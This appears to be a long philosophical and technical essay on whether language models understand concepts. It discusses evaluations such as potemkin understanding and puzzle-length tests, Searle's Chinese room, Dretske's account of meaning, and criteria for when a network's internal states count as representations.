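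A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. It could correctly answer every question in the keystone, the set that would show understanding in a person, and still get other questions wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress visitors. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

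Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often models fail to use concepts they can define. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

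The first of these figures, 0.55, is twice the share of answers that were wrong, which was about 28 per cent. The paper doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1, since a model that guesses whether something is a haiku will be right half the time. The models were much worse at using the concepts than at defining them, but they were clearly better than chance, which reciting a definition would not explain.

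Human students can also recite a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues tried stronger tests that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A pass mark this strict can make fairly reliable performance look like a lack of understanding. The paper also gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but it does not report how often people fail the same tasks.

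In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. GPT-4o therefore contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini hardly ever did. Such contradictions show that a model does not apply one fixed interpretation of a concept, right or wrong. The difference between the two models suggests that this is a fault of particular systems, not of language models in general. However, o3-mini did poorly at grading answers to questions it had written, so its consistency did not carry over to every task.

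### Longer and longer puzzles

A tester can also keep the rules of a problem fixed and make it longer. Someone who has mastered carrying in addition should not suddenly fail when the numbers get a few digits longer. Shojaee and colleagues did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

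They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and took 25 samples for each puzzle at each size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but from eight disks on, almost none of the solutions in its working were correct. Near the collapse, the models also began to write less working, although they mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

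Comparing the puzzles reveals more about memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. It failed at River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than the length of the solution. But the difference could also arise because River Crossing requires some search, whereas a player who knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure never has to search for the next move.

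*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that soon followed, argues that the tests penalised models for the length of the answer rather than for faulty reasoning. One of its authors thanks the language model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. A full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks has 32,767 moves, and the output limit left fewer than two tokens for each move, so no model could write it out. The reply adds that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats, which is too small for six or more pairs. A model's score of zero on those puzzles is therefore not evidence that it reasons poorly.

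These objections account for the failures on the largest puzzles but not for those on smaller ones. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs only 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and River Crossing with three pairs has a solution.

Small slips could explain some of the earlier failures. Suppose a model knows the procedure and gets each move right with probability 0.999. With five disks, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999^31, or about 97 per cent, but with ten disks it drops to 0.999^1023, or about 36 per cent. Accuracy falls even though the model follows the same procedure, because one wrong move spoils the answer. At this rate, however, the model would still solve eight disks about 77 per cent of the time, and measured accuracy fell much more steeply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which a constant rate of slips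 does not predict. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable, or led the model to stop working through them properly.

The *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. This would separate knowing a method from carrying it out at length, but it brings back the original worry about mimicry, because programming textbooks often include programs for the Tower of Hanoi.

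### New problems and new answers

Some benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI series (named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), aim to test systems only on unfamiliar abstract problems. De Leeuw and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 did very well on the first version. Models at first did very badly on the harder second version that followed. Reasoning models improved the scores, systems that write and run their own code improved them again in late 2025, and a third version followed.

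Success on a new problem rules out retrieval of its answer, but several other explanations remain. De Leeuw and colleagues cite the view that o3 succeeded on the first version through massive trial and error. A program that generates thousands of candidate answers and checks each against the examples does not need to have seen the problem before, and may not need much insight if it has enough time and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

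The safest way to avoid contamination is to ask a question that nobody has answered, because there is no answer to store. Yet even a simple adding program passes this test if the numbers are so long that nobody has added them before. In mathematics, a computer can settle an open question by trying candidates until it finds one with the required property. It might also produce a new proof by combining known methods in a new order. Human mathematicians do this too, so it would not make the proof mere mimicry. But the proof's novelty alone would not show whether the machine tried combinations blindly or saw why they should work.

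Gilestro notes that when the program AlphaGeometry solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, some critics accepted the proofs but doubted that it understood mathematics. He treats it as a warning sign when critics object to how a system reached its result rather than to the result itself, though he allows that such an objection can be sound. For critics who accept psychologism, the method is what matters, but they can still meet Gilestro's demand by saying which method would count as understanding and what evidence would reveal it.

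### Reaching the school

Linguists and psychologists distinguish a system's performance, what it outwardly does, from its competence, the underlying knowledge that explains what it can do. Yetman traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrates it with a driver, Maha. She is driving home from work along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, but she later arrives home with the children.

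Maha may have used a map, either on her phone or in her head. She could have tried every possible route until she came to the school. Or she may have followed a rule of thumb, such as taking every right turn, which happens to lead to the school from anywhere in her neighbourhood. She need not have had the rule in mind, because she might find right turns more comfortable when lost. Yetman concludes that her arrival does not show which method she used, and that no behaviour can prove that a system uses representations.

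This is logically right, but further tests can make some explanations much less likely. Suppose the school is ten junctions away and each junction has three onward roads. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 routes of that length, so if Maha arrives within a quarter of an hour, she has not tried most of them. A tester who suspects the right-turn rule can close one of the roads or send her to a different city, where the rule should fail but a map of that city should still work.

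Researchers did something similar with the language model BERT, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Yetman reports that McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT relied on a heuristic, a shortcut rule that works only in some range of cases. The rule was that a sentence follows from another if it uses only words from it. This is often right, but it would also mean that "the lawyer paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the lawyer". BERT did well on the usual test sets, where the shortcut was mostly valid, and failed on sentences chosen so that the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

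Testers have to think of a shortcut before they can design a test to expose it, so a model that passes may be using one that nobody has thought of. For instance, Patel and Pavlick's test with rotated colours rules out memorised colour codes, but not every rule that might still work after the rotation.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. If Maha never reaches the school, she may have no map, or a map with one important street in the wrong place. She may also have a good map but find every road closed, or be too distracted to follow it. A model that has a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but runs out of tokens is like the driver whose roads are closed. GPT-4o, which adds well until the symbols spell out a question, may be more like the distracted driver. Its wrong answers show that its ability to add is easily disturbed, but not whether it added by a procedure, a set of shortcuts or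 a mixture of the two.

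## How meaning could affect what a machine does

GPT-4o often got a sum wrong when the symbols in it happened to spell out an English question, seemingly because the meaning of the words interfered with the arithmetic. But it is hard to see how meaning could interfere with a machine's reasoning, or contribute to it. A computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, such as a voltage or a stored number, so a symbol with the same form has the same effects whatever it stands for.

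In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) describes an older version of the puzzle, which concerns people. Whether someone applies the rules of reason correctly depends on what their thoughts mean, so it seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts and apply the rules to them. Philosophers call this inner person a homunculus, but it explains nothing, because it would have to think too. If nothing in the head understands the thoughts, however, physical causes alone seem to determine how the person reasons, and the meaning of the thoughts seems to have no effect.

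### Semantic engines

Haugeland thinks computers show a way out of this dilemma. He starts with formal systems, which are like games where players move tokens according to rules. To define one, you specify the tokens, the starting position and the moves that each position allows. In peg solitaire, for example, the board has 33 holes, and pegs fill all but the middle one. A peg may jump over its neighbour into an empty hole, and the player then removes the neighbour. It is always clear whether a move is legal. The colour of the pegs makes no difference, and you could play the same game with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board.

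Algebra is also a formal system. One of its rules lets you remove the same term from both sides of an equation, and you can follow that rule by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. An automatic formal system is a physical device that makes such moves by itself, like a chess set that plays without players. Haugeland says a computer is exactly this kind of device. No part of it has to understand the rules, because its physical state determines each step.

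The tokens of a formal system can also stand for things. An interpretation specifies what each token means, and the rules are truth-preserving if they lead from true statements only to other true statements. Suppose that x + 5 = 7 + 5 is true. A device that deletes "+ 5" from both sides will print x = 7, which is also true, although the device has responded only to the shapes of the tokens. Haugeland writes that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He uses Dennett's term "semantic engine" for an automatic formal system with an interpretation under which this holds.

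A semantic engine doesn't need a homunculus to interpret its symbols. The symbols' meanings still have some effect on what the engine does, because the designer chose its rules to fit them, as with the binary adder.

Haugeland also shows how an interpretation can help an observer. Imagine a machine that prints strings of arithmetic symbols that make no sense in the usual notation. They might be in code. There are fifteen symbols (ten digits, four signs for operations and the equals sign), so even if the code only swaps their usual meanings around, there are 15! possible codes, or about 1.3 trillion. Here are three of the strings, with two of the codes:

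| Printed string | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |

Both codes produce equations, but only the second produces true ones. The second code also allows predictions. Suppose the machine prints 7401 and has one more symbol to print. In the second code, 7401 means "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be "×", which stands for three. The observer has used a fact about numbers to predict which mark a physical device will print.

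We can judge a machine's arithmetic by whether its answers are true, but we can't judge its conversation by truth alone. Questions and jokes are neither true nor false, and a true statement can be a senseless reply. If you ask for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is wrong, but it makes more sense than "2 + 7 = 9", which is true. Haugeland admits that nobody knows which rules would preserve good sense the way the rules of logic preserve truth. The makers of language models didn't have to find such rules, because they relied on training to produce whatever does this job.

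### What makes a device an adder

The philosopher Robert Cummins explains what it is for a device to add in his chapter *Interpretational Semantics*. As in Egan's example of an adder, numerals connect the machine's physical states to numbers. Someone presses the buttons for two numbers, and the machine displays a numeral. Let g be the function that pairs each sequence of buttons x with the display y that it causes. The machine adds if there is an interpretation I such that

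g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Cummins compares this to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is the physical process that leads from buttons to display, and the upper span is addition. The towers are the interpretation that connects the symbols to the numbers. If the machine works, both routes across the bridge end at the same place.

Cummins argues that, although a machine in a sense adds because it represents numbers, it is more important that it represents numbers because it adds. Suppose someone crosses the wires of an adding machine, so that it shows "8" where it should show "5". We would say the display is scrambled. Cummins points out that this makes sense only if the display has a meaning in the machine that can differ from its ordinary one, so "5" does not mean five in the machine just because it means five to us.

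This does not fully settle the content of a machine's numerals. Any machine that adds under the usual interpretation also adds under one that doubles the value of every numeral, so that "3" stands for six, because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Cummins would probably not mind, since he holds that this kind of representation is relative to a target. If a model fits two systems, he thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which one it "really" represents.

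A machine that looks up sums in a full table also satisfies the equation, so we cannot use the equation to tell retrieving from computing. Cummins distinguishes satisfying a function from computing it, and notes that planets stay in their orbits without calculating them. To find out whether a machine adds by carrying, we would also have to interpret its intermediate states and look for one that corresponds to the carry.

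### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle denies that a match of this kind could give a machine any understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. The people outside call one batch "a story", another batch "questions" about the story, and the symbols he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this.

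Searle was thinking of programs by the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program should answer no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story does not say. If the rules in the room are good enough, Searle's answers will be as good as a native speaker's. But he will not understand a word of Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks.

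Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, so they have semantics.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and does not guarantee it.
4. Therefore, a program alone does not amount to a mind and does not guarantee one.

Block objected to one elementary kind of processing, while Searle's argument applies to every program. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine that thinks. He also allows that an artificial device might think if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's, but he rejects the claim that running the right program would be enough. A computer simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think. This comparison is not decisive, because a simulated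 adding machine does add. The two sides disagree partly about whether thinking is more like digesting or more like adding.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, so running a program between inputs and outputs is not enough to show that something understands.

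Searle's answer assumes that if he doesn't understand, nothing that runs in him does. Haugeland gives a reason to doubt this. A single physical object can be several machines at once, as when a computer runs a program that imitates a different computer, and what is true of one machine may be false of the other. Someone who has memorised a program for Chinese might likewise be two systems with different abilities. This does not show that the second system understands anything, and Searle is right that its good answers cannot settle the matter, because the example casts doubt on whether such answers are evidence of understanding.

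The robot reply is to give the program cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle says that anyone who replies this way concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

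This objection shows only that the man inside does not understand. Haugeland calls this kind of objection the "hollow shell" strategy because it claims that a machine would lack some inner quality however well it behaved. He points out that what is written in a book has no effect on what the book does, whereas a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met contrary evidence. He finds it hard to see what more the robot would need for those opinions to be its own.

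Searle also answers people who think neural networks are different. He replaces the room with a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, each of whom does the work of one or more units in a network. None of them understands Chinese either. Engineers can also run any network as an ordinary program, one step at a time, so Searle concludes that his original argument covers networks too.

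The argument depends most on step 3, which Searle says is at one level true by definition. If syntax is form considered apart from meaning, then form alone does not guarantee meaning. But a computer that runs a program is a physical object with causes, effects and a past, and step 3 leaves open whether some of these give its symbols meaning. Anyone who replies this way has to say which ones do, and how that meaning could affect the computer's behaviour.

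### The soprano and the rat

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a detailed answer in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. It begins with an example, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, of meaning that has no effect. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but the glass would break even if the words she sang had no meaning. Dretske feared that beliefs might work the same way. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he compares this possibility to a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have been made in Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke.

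Dretske builds up meaning from a simpler relation, which he calls indication. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain it as a strong correlation between two states of affairs. If the fifth ring of a tree is wider than the others, this indicates that the tree grew most in its fifth year. On a stricter version, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives, a state C indicates a condition F only if, in the right background conditions,

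P(F | C) = 1.

Unlike a representation, indication cannot be wrong, because C does not indicate F if C can occur without F. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes a passage in which Dretske treats the capacity for error as essential to anything like meaning.

To get from indication to representation, Dretske distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets off a process, from a structuring cause, which explains why a device is wired so that one state leads to another. Lockery and Stich illustrate the two with a garage door that opens by itself on a hot day. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is the reason the thermostat is connected to the garage door and not to the furnace. Perhaps the owner wants to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke on visitors.

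Dretske's main example is a rat in a cage with a light and a bar. Pressing the bar produces food, but only when the light is on. The rat's brain goes into some state C whenever the light is on, and at first this has nothing to do with pressing the bar. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, C causes the rat to press.

The light is the triggering cause of each press. The structuring cause explains why C, and not some other state of the rat's brain, came to control the movement. According to Dretske, C came to control it because C indicates the light. If C had instead occurred whenever a fan unrelated to the food was running, training would not have given C this role. C therefore controls the movement because of its relation to something outside the rat.

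Dretske holds that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, much as a thermostat's metal strip has the function of indicating the temperature. A state with this kind of function represents what it is supposed to indicate, and can also misrepresent it. If a reflection later puts the rat into C while the light is off, C misrepresents the light as on. Dretske regards C as a simple belief. It leads to pressing only in combination with a desire, so a rat that has just eaten may ignore the light.

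An engineer gave the thermostat's strip its function, but nobody decided which state of the rat's brain would control its paw. This may be why Dretske was willing to attribute beliefs to the rat but denied, in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), that computers handle numerical information in the true sense. He argued that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever handles them.

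Lockery and Stich compare Dretske's account with what biologists know about learning in a sea slug, *Aplysia*. When something touches the slug's siphon, a fleshy spout, sensory neurons activate motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters shocked the slug's tail whenever one particular sensory neuron was active. That neuron's connection to the motor neurons became stronger, while the connection of a neuron not paired with the shock did not strengthen in the same way. Learning strengthened an existing connection rather than creating a new one. Lockery and Stich argue that this is enough for Dretske's account, provided that learning selected the connection because of what the neuron indicated. Training a neural network also adjusts existing connections.

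### What the history explains

Ludwig objects that content comes too late to explain what Dretske uses it to explain. On Dretske's account, C represents the light only after training has made C a cause of pressing, so C's content cannot explain why C became such a cause. The earlier fact that C indicated the light explains this. If we say that the rat presses because C represents the light, and then spell out what "represents" means, we get "C causes pressing because C came to cause some movement because it indicated the light". This explanation contains part of what it is supposed to explain.

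A defender of Dretske could reply that mentioning C's content is a way of pointing to the earlier indication. Ludwig asks why we should not then mention the indication directly. This seems a fair criticism of Dretske's claim to have shown how content causes behaviour. But the rat still differs from the soprano's glass, because a relation between C and the light affected how the rat's brain developed, while no relation between the soprano's words and their subject affected the glass.

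One can also doubt whether even the fact that C indicated something explains why the rat's brain changed. The brain changed because, on particular occasions, C occurred, the rat pressed and food arrived. If these events had coincided by chance the same number of times, the brain would have changed in the same way, although C would not have indicated anything. Dretske can answer that the correlation explains why the events kept occurring together, just as a die's being loaded explains a long run of sixes. A fair die could produce the same run, but when the die is loaded, the loading is still relevant to explaining it.

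It is also unclear exactly what C represents. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, notes that besides the light, C indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich does not think Dretske's notion of function explains why C would represent the light, though the light is the obvious candidate.

Lockery and Stich make the problem harder with an example of Dretske's. Monarch butterflies usually taste foul, and viceroys are harmless butterflies that look like them. A bird that has eaten some monarchs learns to avoid both. Dretske's account suggests that the bird's inner state represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, since they caused the learning. But then, if a rat gets food only some of the times the light is on, its inner state would represent only those times. If the state instead represents everything that produces it, it can never be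 wrong, and Dretske loses the possibility of error that he wanted to explain. Lockery and Stich conclude that his account may describe something useful about animals but is too coarse for human beliefs.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects the comparison between people and devices altogether. Dretske had likened a thermostat that turns on a furnace to a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. The article points out that a Dutch speaker can use *doordat*, which introduces a cause, for the furnace, but would use *aangezien*, which introduces a reason, for the duke. This shows that ordinary speakers distinguish acting for a reason from being set off by a cause, but not that the duke's reason plays no causal part in getting him out of his chair.

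### A duplicate without a history

Ludwig also thinks that Dretske misunderstands what we want to know when we ask why someone did something. We rarely want to know how they learned to do it. If you became convinced that a person, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by citing their beliefs and desires. Dretske's account rules out that explanation, because the person has no relevant history of learning.

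The point is clearer if the newcomer is a copy of a creature with a history. Imagine that an accident assembles an exact copy of the trained rat. When the light comes on, the copy goes into the same brain state as the trained rat and presses the bar. On Dretske's account, the trained rat's state represents the light, but the copy's state represents nothing because no learning gave it a function. In the same conditions, the two rats will behave the same way from then on, so it is hard to believe that a belief explains only the trained rat's behavior.

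Dretske can accept this result. Two banknotes can be physically identical even though one is a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on where it came from. Content might depend on origin in the same way. But a shop's scanner treats both notes alike, so the comparison also revives the original worry that content has no influence on what happens now.

Copying a language model does not normally create a case like this. Engineers copy the file of weights, so the copy's weights still result from the original's training. A true equivalent would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers without having learned anything, much like the table in Block's footnote, which was produced by a cosmic accident instead of by programmers.

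### Three senses of "because of its meaning"

People who disagree about the duplicate may be using "because of its meaning" in different senses. In one sense, a state's meaning has an extra influence on what the device does next, beyond that of its physical form and surroundings. We could test for this influence by keeping the form and surroundings the same, changing only the meaning, and seeing whether the state's effects change. In a computer they never do. As far as anyone knows, the same is true of neurons, so anyone who requires this extra influence would also have to deny that people act because of what their thoughts mean.

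Saying that the rat presses because of what C means can also be a claim about how the state C got its role, namely that C came to control the paw because of its relation to the light. That claim is true of the trained rat but not of its accidental duplicate.

Finally, the phrase may describe a pattern that content predicts. Someone who knows what a device's states stand for can predict what it will do, and what it would have done if those states had been different. Haugeland's code let an observer predict the next symbol in this way. The duplicate rat fits this pattern as well as the original does, which may explain why Ludwig's example is persuasive. When we explain what a five-minute-old person does, we may be relying on the pattern alone.

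However, a pattern can be too easy to find. Addition still works if every numeral stands for double its usual value, and a table of sums also follows the pattern for the sums it lists. The pattern is more informative if it also covers the device's inner states and cases that are new to the device. Philosophers have proposed further conditions that inner states must meet to count as representations.

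### Training by error correction

Training cannot make meaning a present push, because a trained network is still a physical device that responds only to the form of its states. But it might well give a state its role because of what the state indicates. A simple rule for correcting errors shows how. After each example, the training program changes the weight w of a connection from a unit to the output by

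Δw = η × (t − o) × a,

where t is the right output, o is the actual output, a is the unit's activation and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose that a small network has to judge whether the last digits of two numbers produce a carry. Its output should be 1 if they do and −1 if they don't. Three of its units have an activation of 1 in the conditions listed below and 0 otherwise. All the weights start at zero, so the output does too. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 45 of them produce a carry. With η = 0.01, these are the changes after one pass through all the pairs, if the program adds up the corrections before applying them:

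| Unit is active when | Active with a carry | Active without a carry | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last digits add up to 10 or more | 45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| The first number's last digit is 5 or more | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| The first number is odd | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The first unit gains the most influence because its activity correlates with carries, and the last gains none because its activity is unrelated to them. This closely resembles Dretske's explanation of why C came to control the rat's paw. No engineer has decided which unit should drive the output. In a network with several layers, training does more than it does in Dretske's example, because it also changes when the units are active. It can therefore create the indicators as well as give them a role.

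The unit in the middle row does not fit Dretske's account exactly. It gains influence even though it is active without a carry in 15 cases out of 50, so it does not indicate a carry in his strict sense, which requires a probability of 1. Error correction rewards anything that helps, including unreliable shortcuts like the one McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. Animal learning can also reward unreliable signs. An animal that flees at every rustle may be wrong nineteen times out of twenty and still be better off than one that waits to see the predator. Dretske could relax his definition, but he would then need another way to determine what the unit represents, since it could be a mistaken sign of a carry in those 15 cases or a correct sign of a high digit in all 50.

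Memorisation can pass the historical test too. A larger network might contain a unit that is active exactly when the string "36 + 48 =" appears, and training might connect the unit to "84" for that reason. By Dretske's standard, the unit could represent the arrival of the string. The test therefore does not distinguish a network that retrieves the sum from one that works it out.

Ludwig doubts that the rat's kind of learning could account for human beliefs, because a belief has no fixed effect. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may insult them back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. The rat's state leads to only one movement. Error correction partly answers this objection, because it adjusts many connections over many examples and so can shape a state whose effects depend on other states.

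Ludwig makes a related point that is harder to answer. Reinforcement depends only on the stimuli that reach the learner, not on the distant things they come from. When a language model learns to predict text, each correction depends on tokens. A state that correlates with rain will also correlate with words about rain, and the correction is the same whichever we take the state to represent. This leaves open whether a model's states represent the world or only text.

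Dretske's remark about relevance raises a different problem, because a hungry rat benefits from finding food, whereas a network does not obviously benefit from producing a correct sum. The engineers wanted correct sums, and they chose the examples and the rule for correcting errors. A trained network therefore falls between the thermostat, whose maker gave its strip a function, and the rat, which learned for its own benefit.

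Training may not produce the pattern that content predicts, since a network might add correctly without any state that corresponds to a carry. But researchers can look for the pattern in a trained network without knowing how it learned. For example, they might find a unit that seems to stand for the carry and switch it off while the network adds 36 and 48. If the unit does stand for the carry, the network should answer 74 instead of 84.

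## When an internal state counts as a representation

If the network does answer 74 with the unit switched off, an engineer would probably say that the unit represents the carry. But many engineers would have called it a representation before the experiment, because in machine learning the word can cover any internal state between a network's input and its output. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find this usage harmless and helpful in engineering. It causes trouble when someone uses it to draw conclusions about minds, because even a network that has only memorised its examples has representations in this sense.

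The philosopher William Ramsey saw the same thing happening in the study of the mind. In a 2017 passage that Yetman quotes, he complains that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he calls vacuous. Everyone agrees that something happens in the head between seeing a dog and saying "dog". If "representation" is only a name for whatever that is, nobody could deny that brains and networks use representations, but saying so would not explain how they work.

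### Relays and representations

In *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of his 2007 book, Ramsey discusses what he calls the "job description challenge". Anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it serves as one. A bicycle chain passes the pedals' movement to the wheel, and its speed is a reliable sign of how fast the rider is pedalling, but nobody thinks the chain represents the pedals.

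*Representation and mental representation* (Rupert, 2018) sets out Ramsey's argument against theories, such as Dretske's, that explain content by causes and correlations. Such relations occur throughout nature, including in thermostats and the immune system, where Ramsey sees no representation. He concludes that a state with only these relations to the world is merely a relay in a causal chain.

Rupert replies that the same reasoning would eliminate almost everything that scientists study outside fundamental physics. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, including when a cell transcribes its DNA, but no one infers from this that nucleic acids have no distinctive role in biology. Ramsey told Rupert that he had a deeper worry, which is that in a brain these relations only pass on an effect, as they do in a thermostat.

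Rupert argues that an internal state must meet three conditions to count as a mental representation. It must belong to a mental system, whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must contribute to that behaviour partly by tracking the things the behaviour concerns. And it must owe this role to distinctively cognitive processing, such as backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error during training. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. They help a person see a table, which the person may then put a cup on or push against a door. The cells are among the causes of this behaviour, but they don't trigger any one movement.

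This shows that correlation can be part of representation even though it is also common where nothing is represented. Rupert's conditions are less useful when applied to machines. Backpropagation trains both networks that memorise and networks that work answers out, so it does not distinguish between them. And anyone using representations as evidence that a machine thinks cannot start by assuming that the machine is a mental system.

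### How much information a state carries

Information theory gives a way to measure correlation. The entropy H of a feature is the average surprise at learning its value, where an outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log2(p) bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between an internal state R and a feature z is the amount by which knowing R reduces the entropy of z:

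I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z | R) is the entropy that z still has, on average, for someone who knows R.

Suppose that half of a translation program's inputs are in English and half in French, and that a state with two values matches the language 90 per cent of the time, whichever language it is. Without the state, H(z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the state, one language has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so

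H(z | R) = −0.9 × log2(0.9) − 0.1 × log2(0.1) ≈ 0.47.

The state therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the language. That is only about half of the 1 bit needed to identify the language, even though the state is right nine times out of ten. A state that matched the language half the time would carry no information about it.

The same calculation works for the small network that learned to detect carries. Its three units carry these amounts of information across the 100 pairs of last digits:

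| Unit is active when | Information about the carry | Weight after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| The last digits add up to 10 or more | 0.99 bits | +0.45 |
| The first number's last digit is 5 or more | 0.19 bits | +0.20 |
| The first number is odd | 0.007 bits | 0 |

Even the last unit provides a little information about carries, because odd digits are on average slightly larger than even ones. But its weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output, and it would be strange to say that the network uses it to represent carries.

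There are other reasons why carrying information is not enough for representation. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but does not represent the ink. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the streets carry as much information about the map as the map carries about them.

The measure also does not distinguish being right from being wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. It gives the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Likewise,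 a state that matched the language of the input only 10 per cent of the time would still carry 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew this could assume the opposite of what it indicated.

### Information that the system uses

Most philosophical accounts say that something must be used in some way to count as a representation. For example, a driver uses the streets shown on a map to find the way, but the kind of ink they are printed in makes no difference.

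The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose main book on the subject appeared in 2018, holds that representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task or function. The relation may be a correlation, like the one between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, like the one between distances on a map and distances between places. Learning or natural selection usually explains why a system performs the task reliably. One of Shea's examples, which Yetman borrows, is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. An explanation in terms of nerve cells would differ for each route, but one that refers to representations of the feeder and the surrounding space covers them all.

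Shea's theory is also less strict than Dretske's about accidental duplicates. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a person assembled by a lightning strike would at first have no settled representations, but thinks the person would acquire them by learning from success and failure. By the same reasoning, the duplicate rat would begin to represent the light after earning some food of its own.

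Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns such ideas into criteria for language models. She imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To assess this explanation, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding considers a system S performing a task D, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. For each input s, the system computes activations h(s), and h(D) is the whole pattern of these activations across the task. The pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

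- **Information:** h(D) bears information about Z.
- **Use:** S uses that information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in D.

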